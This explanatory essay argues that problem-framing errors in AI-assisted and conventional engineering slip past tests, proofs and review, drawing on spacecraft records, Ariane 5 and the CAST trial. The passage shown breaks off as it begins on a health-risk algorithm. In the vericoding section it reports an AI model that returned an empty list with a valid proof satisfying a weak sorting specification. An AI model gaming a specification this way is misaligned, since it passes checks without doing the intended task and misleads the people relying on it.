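# Why the problem-framing step escapes verification in AI-assisted research and engineering

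## What problem framing is and what verification checks

Problem framing means deciding what problem to solve, how to divide it up and what to assume. Most of it happens before anyone writes a program, proves a theorem or runs an experiment. Verification comes later, when a person or a computer checks the work against a written statement of what it should deliver. Engineers and scientists have good methods of verification, and AI has reduced the work some of them take. But most of these methods take the framing as given, so work can pass all of them and still solve the wrong problem.

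Suppose a programmer needs software that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores the input and returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. *Week 9*, a chapter of an online programming course, uses this example and adds the missing condition that the output must contain the same elements as the input. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a different program that passes the same faulty check by overwriting the list with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the list's length.

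The mistake turns up outside classrooms too. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of specifications in formal languages and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. One specification was meant to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It did tie the output to the input, by requiring that a number be in the output if and only if it was in the input and occurred exactly once in the output. An empty output always satisfies this condition, because both halves are then false for every number, and an AI model returned the empty list along with a valid proof. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. They point out that these were still valid tasks, but not the ones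 people had intended.

### The choices inside a framing

Formulation is the choice of what problem to solve, including which outcome counts as success. The sorting programmer made a mistake at this step. Decomposition is the choice of how to divide the problem into parts. Assumptions are what people take as given about the inputs, the users and the surrounding world.

Ordinary requests leave much of the problem unspecified. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A human developer might ask which is meant, while an AI model typically writes code for the first reading without asking.

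A recent example of decomposition is a software product that a small team at OpenAI built entirely with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the engineers divided each business area of the product into fixed layers and let code depend on other layers in only one direction. Anything that cut across the layers, such as login, had to come in through a single interface. The agents then worked within that division.

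An assumption about the environment can be as simple as a measurement. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a lift whose sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor. If the car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops, a program that cuts the motor when the sensor switches on leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If the car coasts 11 inches, the same program leaves it nearly three inches too high.

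Researchers make the same choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its researchers wanted to know how often sessions succeed, but they could not observe what happened to the work afterwards. They chose a formulation that measured success from the session transcripts, using signs such as passing tests or a user's explicit approval. This measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Their decomposition divided the decisions in each session into planning and execution. They also assumed that an AI model could read the transcripts reliably, and partly tested this against automatic logs of code changes. The proxy may have affected the findings. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, slightly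 above software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may simply be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for.

Framing choices usually come early, but people revisit them, or make new ones without noticing, as the work goes on. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, argues that people should describe a problem separately from its solution, but that in practice they never fully can. A user who sees an early prototype will think of new things she wants. In some projects, people find out whether there is a problem at all only by trying to build something.

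### Requirements, specifications and two sorts of error

Easterbrook uses a locked door to distinguish requirements from specifications, two words that people often use interchangeably. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the work is done. In this example, the requirement is that only authorised staff enter the building. A computer can't sense who is authorised, but it can sense key presses, so the engineer writes a specification such as "unlock the door when someone enters a valid password". More generally, a specification is the written or formal statement of what a program, proof or study must deliver, and people check the work against it. The engineer assumes that staff will remember their passwords and keep them to themselves, so that meeting the door's specification also meets the requirement. That assumption may hold in an office, but in a care home where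 residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the software would meet its specification and anyone could still walk in.

Verification checks that a piece of work meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification, or the finished work, serves its intended purpose. In NASA's *Product Validation*, part of the agency's guidance for engineers, verification means producing evidence for every "shall" statement in the specification, while validation means trying the product in its intended environment, with its real operators where possible. Easterbrook's definition of verification also includes checking that the specification would deliver the stated requirement if the stated assumptions hold. Under either definition, checking whether the requirements and assumptions are the right ones is part of validation.

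Engineers know that a product can pass verification and fail validation. NASA warns that this can lead to delay, extensive rework and sometimes cancellation, and recommends talking to users early and often. It also tells its software teams to validate requirements before the main building work begins. So people can check a framing, and some organisations require them to, but the check is harder to automate. A computer can compare a program with a precise specification, but Lahiri points out that the only final authority on the specification itself is the user, whose intention may exist only in their head.

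An execution error is a fault in carrying out the work under a given framing. If the lift program starts the motor in the wrong direction, a test against the specification should catch it. A framing error is a fault in the formulation, decomposition or assumptions, which correct execution then carries into the result. The wrong figure for how far the lift coasts is a framing error, and better programming will not fix it. Both kinds of error can be deadly. Jackson attributes the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to fairly straightforward programming errors, and distinguishes them from disasters in which the software met its specification.

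### What the common checks take as given

A test suite pairs inputs with the outputs a program should produce. A computer runs the program on each input and compares the result with the expected output. This takes little effort and catches many execution errors, but it covers only finitely many inputs, and someone has to choose the inputs and decide which outputs are correct. A programmer who misreads "remove duplicates" will write the same misreading into the program and the tests, so the program will pass. Anyone who relies on the tests also assumes that conditions during testing resemble conditions in use.

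A formal proof goes further by showing that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. The programmer or an AI model writes the proof, and a second program checks each step. This first requires translating the intended behaviour from ordinary language into a statement that a computer can check. The translation is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when AI does it, and it is faithful if it captures exactly the intended meaning.

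*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) uses a small search problem to show how translating a task into a specification can fail. The task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. For 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is position 1, counting from zero. A specification that asks only for a position holding a 20 also accepts position 3, so a wrong program could be proved correct. Another version permits only lists in which every number is larger than the last, so a proof against it doesn't cover the list above, where 20 repeats. A specification can also be too strict about outputs, for instance by not allowing the answer "not found", and then a correct program may fail the check. Somebody at least sees that failure, whereas the check succeeds when the specification is too weak, so nobody has a reason to look again. Anyone who trusts the proof is trusting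 the specification, the checking program and its model of the computer.

Peer review is the assessment of a study by other specialists, usually before a journal publishes it. Reviewers ask whether the methods suit the question and whether the results support the conclusions. They usually work from the manuscript without repeating the experiment, so they assume that the authors collected the data as described. Unlike a test suite, peer review can also challenge the framing, and good reviewers do object when the outcome was a poor proxy or the question was badly put. But reviewers of results see the study after the data have been collected, when changing the outcome measure may require a different study.

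An AI agent can also check its own work by running tests, rereading its changes, or operating the finished program and comparing the results with its brief, the instructions and materials it received at the start. In the OpenAI project that Lopopolo describes, the agent reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised until all of them approved. Such checks take the brief and whatever else the agent can find as given. If engineers agree on a rule in a chat thread and nobody copies it into the project's files, the agent has no access to the rule and cannot detect that it has broken it. Adding more reviewing agents may not help if they all read the same brief, because supposedly independent versions or reviews can fail on the same case for a shared reason. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

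### How effort has moved towards the brief

Framing errors are much older than AI, but they have become more pressing because AI now does much of the execution and some of the checking, while people still write the brief. In sessions Anthropic studied from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions on average but only about 20% of the execution decisions. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done, so they are close to framing. Claude made the other 30% of planning decisions, which means an AI system already does some of the framing, and the user may not have reviewed it.

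The OpenAI project is a more extreme case. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven produced about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Agents also wrote the tests and did almost all of the reviewing. According to Lopopolo, the engineers set priorities, broke large goals into smaller ones, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the outcomes. This is one company's account of its own product, and Lopopolo cautions against assuming that other teams could work this way without similar investment in tools.

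Most firms probably look different. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that much of the gain did not reach the firms' output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. People at these firms evidently spend much of their effort checking what the agents produce, which leaves less time to ask whether the agents had the right task.

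Some evidence suggests that the quality of the brief matters. In Anthropic's data, 15% of sessions with novice users reached verified success, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users at an intermediate level or above, after adjustment for the type and value of the work. The researchers counted precise framing of directions as one sign of expertise. The comparison is suggestive at best, because AI models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a clearly worded session may be easier to recognise as a success.

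## Why a check inherits the framing it was built from

Whoever checks a piece of work has to compare it with something, usually a specification derived from the framing. If the framing is wrong, the specification will probably be wrong in the same way. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system is for before others build it, have made this point precise with a short logical argument. Michael Jackson, who devised the lift example, and the computer scientist Zave set it out in 1997 in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*.

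### How a specification serves a requirement

Let R be the requirement and S the specification, which covers only what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world, such as its sensors and switches. W is domain knowledge, meaning facts about the world that people rely on and that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. The system serves its purpose if R follows from W and S together:

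W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R without using any further facts about the world.

Easterbrook works through an example from aviation, which he credits to Jackson. Pilots use reverse thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, and engaging it in the air is especially dangerous. So R is that reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time. The software can't sense "moving on the runway", but it can read sensors that send pulses when the wheels turn. The engineers therefore rely on three statements:

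- S: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the sensors are sending pulses.
- W1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Chained together, these give R.

Testers can check the program against S by switching the pulses on and off in as many operating modes as they have time for, and a proof can cover every mode. Neither method requires anyone to think about runways. Jackson sees this as a benefit of specifications, because programmers can reason about their software without mentioning the surrounding world or the customer's requirement. Aircraft experts and software experts can then work separately. But it also means that the people who write the checks have little reason to notice a mistake in W or R.

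### What can be wrong when the program is right

W2 proved false on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the touchdown, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The accident had several causes, and the aircraft's real logic was more complicated than S. *From Worlds to Machines* (van Lamsweerde, 2009) suggests that the designers may have relied on W2 without stating it. W2 fails when a plane aquaplanes, sliding over water without turning its wheels. A test of the simplified program under those conditions would have passed, because S demands no reverse thrust when there are no pulses.

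S can also be too weak for R even if every belief about the world is true. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but a program that always returns 1 and C provably meets the specification. If the programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Formal checking could catch this fault in principle. Easterbrook notes that if engineers wrote down R, W and S precisely enough, a computer could check whether R follows from W and S. In practice that much precision is hard and perhaps expensive, so people usually check this by hand, if at all.

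Finally, R itself may not be what people need, often because nobody wrote down the obvious. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, notes that customers tend to leave some expectations unstated, such as that a system should not hurt them or lose their data. Rushby also describes DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs. For 33 of these, the people doing the checking must be independent of the developers. All 71 concern whether the specification satisfies the requirements or whether the program satisfies the specification. Somebody has to settle elsewhere whether the requirements match the customer's intent and whether the assumptions match the world.

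### Parts that fail together

Dividing a problem into parts adds another way to fail. Van Lamsweerde's main example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises. The designers reason that the engine speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver does this to move off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so on a hot day the handbrake could release while the driver is sitting in the car with no intention of moving off.

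The handbrake controller and the air conditioner can both meet their specifications, but the car works only if what the designers of each part assumed about the other parts is also true. A test of the handbrake controller alone won't reveal the problem, because the tester supplies the engine speeds and will probably raise them only to represent a driver pressing the accelerator. A test of the whole car will reveal it only if someone thinks to switch on the air conditioning. Van Lamsweerde points out that air conditioning seems to have nothing to do with handbrakes, so a team could easily leave it out of scope.

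Rushby thinks such surprises are common. A system may violate a safety requirement because that requirement conflicts with its ordinary ones, but more often it does so because some component, or another system it interacts with, has behaved in a way that nobody anticipated. The behaviour may have nothing to do with software. One component might overheat another or strain its power supply.

### How checking changes the mix of errors

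An example with invented numbers shows what happens when checks share the framing of the work. Suppose a team takes on 100 tasks and misframes 10 of them, so that even perfect execution of those 10 gives a wrong result. Execution is right 70% of the time, whatever the framing. Of the 90 well-framed tasks, 63 come out right and 27 contain execution errors. All 10 misframed tasks come out wrong, and 3 of them also contain execution errors. Misframed tasks therefore account for 10 of the 37 wrong results, or 27%.

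Suppose the team adds checks that catch 95% of execution errors and never reject correct work. Among the well-framed tasks, the 63 right results pass, along with an average of 1.35 wrong ones. Among the misframed tasks, the 7 that were executed correctly pass because their checks share the mistaken framing. An average of 0.15 of the other 3 also pass. The team accepts about 71.5 results, of which about 8.5 are wrong, and 7.15 of the wrong ones (84%) come from misframed tasks.

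The checks cut the proportion of wrong results from 37% to 12%, so they are well worth having. But misframed work makes up 10% of the results both before and after checking. Even if the checks caught every execution error, 7 of the 70 results the team accepted would be wrong.

The last two rows of the table show how the results change if an additional check catches some of the misframed work that would otherwise pass.

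| Checking | Results accepted | Wrong results among them | Share of wrong results due to framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37 (37%) | 27% |
| Catches 95% of execution errors | 71.5 | 8.5 (12%) | 84% |
| Catches all execution errors | 70 | 7 (10%) | 100% |
| Catches 95% of execution errors and half of the remaining misframed work | 67.9 | 4.9 (7%) | 73% |
| Catches 95% of execution errors and 95% of the remaining misframed work | 64.7 | 1.7 (3%) | 21% |

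Framing would still be the main source of error unless the additional check caught about four-fifths of the remaining misframed work. This depends partly on how common misframing is. If only 2 tasks in 100 were misframed, framing would account for 6% of wrong results before checking and 49% afterwards.

The most important assumption here is that misframed work passes checks as easily as well-framed work. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, give some theoretical support for a weaker version of it. They modelled how confident an expert should be in a system that has passed both a proof against its specification and a series of tests. Testers judge whether each output is right using what engineers call an oracle. In the model, the oracle's correctness depends on the specification's, so an expert who doubts the specification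 should also have doubts about the tests. Adding a second kind of evidence still helped, and in one reasonably plausible example it cut the doubt to a third. But Littlewood and Wright expect two methods to give less confidence when doubts about them are linked than when those doubts are independent.

Some of the other assumptions matter less. If the team redoes rejected work until it passes, the percentages among accepted results stay the same. If badly framed tasks are also harder to execute, more of them will fail their checks, and framing will account for somewhat less of the remaining error.

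The calculation also treats every misframed result as wrong, whereas many framing errors do harm only occasionally. W2, for example, holds on most landings. In Rushby's formula, the chance that a system fails on a given use equals the chance that it is faulty multiplied by the chance that a faulty system fails on that use. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the system is faulty, and a faulty system fails once in 100 uses, the overall chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 per use. The table is therefore a better guide to how many accepted pieces of work contain a mistake than to how often those mistakes do harm.

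Jackson writes in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that there is good reason to think most serious software failures have causes other than a program's failure to meet its specification. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, goes further and attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. Even if both are right about software in use, framing errors may have been a small minority of the mistakes people made while building it, because checking removes the mistakes that violate the specification.

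### When the work itself exposes a bad framing

One objection is that people often discover a bad framing by trying to carry out the work. They do, and Jackson gives an example. Suppose a customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An engineer who tries to specify this will find it impossible with ordinary lift equipment, because no sensor shows which passenger pressed which button. Smith similarly argues that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their assumptions, and that they often find bugs along the way that the finished proof would not have identified.

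Contradictions in the assumptions behind a proof do not always show up as errors. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker working from such assumptions could accept any program. Van Lamsweerde's version of the W, S, R argument therefore explicitly requires the statements to be consistent, which somebody has to check separately.

Surprising results can also expose a bad framing. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Smith reports that the officials who assessed the threat doubted the warning because international tensions were not particularly high, the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of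 the software would probably not have helped, since people who forgot the moon when designing the system would have left it out of the specification too.

The officials who assessed the threat could be surprised because they had expectations that did not come from the radar system. Easterbrook makes the general point in a blog post that links surprise to falsifiability, the idea that evidence must be able to contradict a theory. Surprise requires a prior expectation that the model can fail to meet. If a misframed analysis produces a number in the range everyone expected, nobody will be surprised. The amount of misframed work caught this way must vary a great deal with how odd the results look and who sees them.

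### Checking a framing against a wider one

People can check a program against a specification, but they can also check the specification against a requirement, and the requirement against a higher aim. Van Lamsweerde recommends chaining arguments in this way. In the handbrake example, the chain runs from engine speed to the accelerator pedal, and from the pedal to the driver's wish to move off. Each link is an assumption that an engineer can question by supposing it is false and asking what could make it so. The first link fails, for example, if the air conditioner raises the engine speed when nobody is touching the pedal. Van Lamsweerde notes that there is a formal method for this search, which works backwards using known facts about the domain. Presumably it will find the air conditioner only if somebody has recorded that air conditioners raise the engine speed.

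So a framing error at one level can be an ordinary, detectable mistake at the next. But the wider check has its own framing, which would need a still wider check, and so on without end. Wider checks are still useful, even though this regress rules out certainty. An engineer who finds the air conditioner has found a real fault, whatever assumptions remain higher up. In practice the chain stops at what the customer wants, which nobody can deduce from anything else. Rushby describes this intent as psychological or institutional. The evidence for it will presumably be a record of how the engineers asked people what they wanted and looked for mistakes and omissions in the answers.

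The W, S, R argument doesn't imply that proofs are worthless, even though researchers have found bugs in formally verified systems. If W is true, S is strong enough and the computer behaves as expected, a proof that the program meets S is very good evidence for R. The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988, arguing that program verification is impossible in principle because a program runs on a physical computer, and no proof about an abstract object can guarantee what a physical one will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, rejects this, alluding to the effectiveness of mathematics in describing the physical world.

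### Where framing ends and execution begins

A further objection is that the line between framing and execution depends on whose task is being considered. Easterbrook points out that an overall design describes how a system will work but also determines what each component has to do. The lift programmer takes it as given that the car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. For the engineer assigned to measure that distance, the figure is a result, and getting it wrong is an execution error.

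In a longer chain that Smith describes, the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician programs a computer to tell two volts from four on a single wire. Smith asks whose intention the program must match to be correct.

This objection is right, so a team must choose a specification before it can count framing errors. But the problem remains, because once the team has chosen a check, the framing is whatever that check takes as given. In the calculation, the team could write a broader specification and reclassify some of the 10 misframed tasks as badly executed, but it would accept just as many wrong results until somebody checked the work against that specification.

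### Information from outside the framing

A check's chance of catching a framing error therefore depends mainly on whether it uses information from outside the framing. The wheel-pulse tests use none, because the testers get both the inputs and the right answers from S, whereas the officials who doubted the missile warning used a great deal.

Some checks look more independent than they are. Smith warns that a simulation tests a program against the designers' model of the world but doesn't test whether that model is right. If the designers of a landing simulator believed W2, the simulated wheels would turn whenever the simulated plane moved along the runway, and the software would pass every time. Similarly, several studies that share an assumption can reach the same conclusion without having tested it.

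Testing the work in the world is the most direct way to get outside information. Smith gives the example of an industrial robot that builds an internal picture of a wheel on a conveyor belt and then reaches for the wheel. If the picture is wrong, the claws will not close on the wheel, and force sensors can detect the miss. But people learn from such attempts only if they can detect the mismatch, interpret it and survive it. Smith was writing about the missile defence system the United States was planning in the 1980s, which nobody could test in a real nuclear attack.

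People are the other main source. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research in the field, reports that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the domain in which the system will operate. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, which looks for inputs that make different AI-written versions of a program produce different outputs, then asks the user which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written code without the tool and 84% with it. The questions helped because the answers came from the user, who knew what the program was for.

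The outside information also has to bear on the part of the framing that is wrong. A user who answers TiCoder's questions can correct a misreading of R, but may not know whether an aircraft's wheels turn on a wet runway. A trial landing in the rain would show that W2 is false, but not whether the airline had asked for the right aircraft.

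## Failure records from spacecraft software and medical research

If checks catch most execution errors but let framing errors through, framing errors should make up a growing share of the faults that remain after each round of checking. Spacecraft records offer a rough way to test this. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, file a report when a spacecraft or its software surprises them, both in testing and in flight. Researchers have since studied these reports to find the causes. In medical research, which has no equivalent logbook, randomised trials have sometimes exposed a bad framing behind a widely accepted practice.

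### Errors found before launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo missions to the outer planets. Engineers found the errors during integration and system testing, when they joined the finished parts and ran them as a whole. Lutz classified 209 of the errors (54%), 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

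For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had put it there, and what about the team's way of working had made that mistake likely. About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. Others were limits set to the wrong value or missing operations, such as a check that incoming data were reasonable. The main human mistake behind all of these was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. The remaining faults were at interfaces, where one component exchanges signals or data with another. Most of these came from poor communication between teams, often software developers and systems engineers.

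Not all of these are framing errors. If a programmer misreads a correctly stated requirement, the program violates its specification, which is an execution error. A requirement that nobody identified is a framing error, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Programmers normally test each module on its own before integration, so they had probably fixed many simple coding mistakes before these records began.

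Still, the engineers caught these errors before launch, including the ones that came from missing requirements. That counts against any strong claim that framing errors escape verification. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found more examples in 463 reports from integration and system testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers. Of these reports, 218 led to a change in the flight software, and 46 of the 218 (21%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. In one case, nobody had recognised until the tests that a component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement.

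Many of the new requirements came from subtle dependencies between software components, or between software and hardware. An integration test can reveal these dependencies because it uses the real motor or another team's real program, which may not behave as the specification's author expected. The test therefore provides information from outside the problem framing, even if the engineers only meant to check that the parts worked together.

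False alarms were also informative. In an earlier set of 326 rover reports, Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, counted 65 that involved new or misunderstood requirements. In 27 of these, the software worked as intended but the tester had expected something else. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but the component carried them out when it next started up. This matched the specification, so a check against the specification alone would not have flagged it. An operator with the same mistaken expectation could have caused a serious problem during the mission.

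### What was left for flight

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 reports of the most critical problems on seven spacecraft after launch. Of these reports, 44 called for changes to the flight software. In 15 cases the engineers changed only the code, in nine they changed the design logic, and in 11 they added a new requirement. Most of the other nine were unclassified or involved repairs to earlier patches.

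New requirements therefore accounted for 25% of the flight-software cases after launch, compared with 21% in the rover tests. If testing removed execution errors far more efficiently than framing errors, the difference would probably be larger. But the comparison is loose because the flight reports cover only critical problems, on different spacecraft from the rovers, and 11 cases are very few.

The results surprised Lutz and Mikulski, because none of the 11 cases involved correcting an existing requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events, such as an outflow of debris that left one spacecraft temporarily unable to determine its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware, for example after a damaged solar panel failed to deploy. A broken panel is arguably not a framing error unless the designers should have planned for it. Lutz and Mikulski suggest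 that testing is good at removing defects in requirements. They also find it difficult to see how better work on requirements before launch could have prevented the remaining cases.

Their count may miss some of the worst cases, because it sorts problems by what engineers changed afterwards. NASA lost two of the seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, before anyone could send a correction.

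Counts like these also depend on how researchers classify misunderstood interfaces. In a NASA article (2013), an engineer describes a review that identified 130 root causes of problems in spacecraft development. Most came from a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface rather than from coding errors. But in slides from NASA (2016), coding, interface and integration faults together were nearly as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. The article groups interfaces with requirements and the slides group them with coding, so the two could disagree even if they described the same faults.

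### Fifty-five incidents in use

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which automation in systems in use did something unexpected or failed to act. Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, worked with two assessment teams to find them. Each incident led to a loss, a delay or a close call. About 90% were in aerospace, and the rest were well-known medical and commercial cases.

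The teams judged that 40% of the incidents involved absent code, meaning that adding something to the program could have prevented the problem. This covers missing requirements, unexpected inputs and gaps in what engineers understood about the physical world. They judged that 16% of the incidents could not have been foreseen with reasonable effort, including some in which engineers had studied the aerodynamics without fully understanding them. Traditional programming errors accounted for only 10 of the 55 incidents (18%, although the paper's abstract gives 16%).

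In 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. Engineers can detect a stopped program with a simple timer, but detecting wrong output requires a person or a separate system with an independent way to determine what the output should be.

The 40% may not be the share of failures caused by bad requirements. Prokop accepts that one could equate missing code with missing requirements, but doubts that this is fair, because in practice people write requirements in far less detail than it would have taken to avert many of these failures. In 2007, computers on F-22 fighter aircraft crashed as the planes crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement for this, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. An unstated assumption about where an aircraft will fly is still a framing error,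 but longer requirements documents may not be the best remedy.

The teams also knew the outcome of each failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators can often identify code that would have saved it, but they find it much harder to determine whether anyone could have known to write that code. Prokop describes several of the categories as subjective and leaves open why people programmed the software as they did.

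The 55 incidents also exclude software that worked. If a designer makes a doubtful assumption and it never causes a failure, the list will not contain it. The list therefore can't show how often framings are unsound, or whether a framing error is more likely than a coding error to survive testing. Experiments that give many people the same task are better suited to these questions, because the researchers see every attempt.

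### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. That July, an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported that the fault was in software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The rocket measured its own motion with two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby. Each ran an alignment function that was useful only before lift-off. Easterbrook (2005) explains in lecture slides on the accident that Ariane 4's engineers had left this function running for 40 seconds longer in case the countdown paused in its last few seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change working software.

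The alignment function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The programmers had identified seven conversions that were at risk of failing and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that those values either could not physically grow too large or had a wide margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

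About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the number became too large and the conversion failed. The standby system shut down first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second. Their designers had assumed that any such fault would be a random hardware failure, in which case switching to the other unit would make sense. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so this was a common-mode failure. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. In response, the computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

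The inertial system had passed its supplier's tests, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification it was tested against. Engineers also simulated the complete flight, but they used software models in place of the real inertial systems, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. All the major partners took part in the reviews, which did not uncover the problem either.

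After the accident, engineers ran the inertial software in a simulation with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The board concluded that such a test before the flight would have revealed the fault. The project already had the new rocket's path, so it only needed to decide to test the old software under the new conditions.

People still disagree about what sort of error this was. Prokop classifies it as a traditional programming error that did not involve missing code, which is reasonable, since programmers are supposed to guard against overflow. Leveson, in a paper on spacecraft accidents, repeats the board's finding of specification and design errors. That seems more accurate, because the programmers had considered the overflow and ruled it out on an assumption that was correct for the earlier rocket. Prokop's dataset has only 55 incidents, so moving this one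 to another category would cut the share of programming errors from 18% to 16%. Leveson also notes that the investigators of several accidents blamed the software but never looked into how it had been developed. Their reports therefore don't show whether the framing was at fault.

Sometimes people ask the right question and get the wrong answer. According to Prokop's summary, the Mars Polar Lander shut down its engine too early because its software misinterpreted a signal as a landing. Analysts had listed this sensor problem as a possible failure before the descent, according to the accident board's findings quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. After the contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, the safety team had no remaining concerns. The analysts had looked beyond the specification, but the reassurance relied on the contractor's account of work that contained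 the error.

### Heart drugs that improved the wrong measurement

A mistaken framing can last much longer in medicine than in a rocket flight, because each patient's outcome has many possible causes. The treatment of irregular heartbeats is a well-known example. People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths, and they were already prescribing encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed them very effectively.

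The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats saved lives. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, and they left patients for whom they found none out of the main comparison. They then randomly assigned the rest to continue on their drug or take a placebo. Everyone in the main comparison had therefore already responded well by the measure doctors used in ordinary practice.

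Echt and colleagues reported the results in 1991, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent, accounted for 43 deaths or cardiac arrests in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The researchers had stopped giving both drugs once the excess deaths became clear.

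Doctors had framed the problem wrongly by defining success as fewer extra beats, a proxy for survival. A more careful count of beats would only have confirmed that the drugs worked by that measure. The number of deaths in a comparable group not taking the drugs exposed the error. No doctor could have obtained this information from their own patients, because a death after a heart attack looks like a result of the heart attack.

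Medical researchers designed CAST because they knew that nobody had established that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. So the profession did check its framing, but only after the drugs were in use. Other proxies have passed the same kind of test. Lowering high blood pressure, for instance, does reduce strokes. CAST shows that a plausible proxy can be disastrously wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

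### An algorithm that predicted cost accurately

A proxy can mislead people even when a computer predicts it correctly. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Some choose these patients using commercial algorithms that give each person a risk score. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

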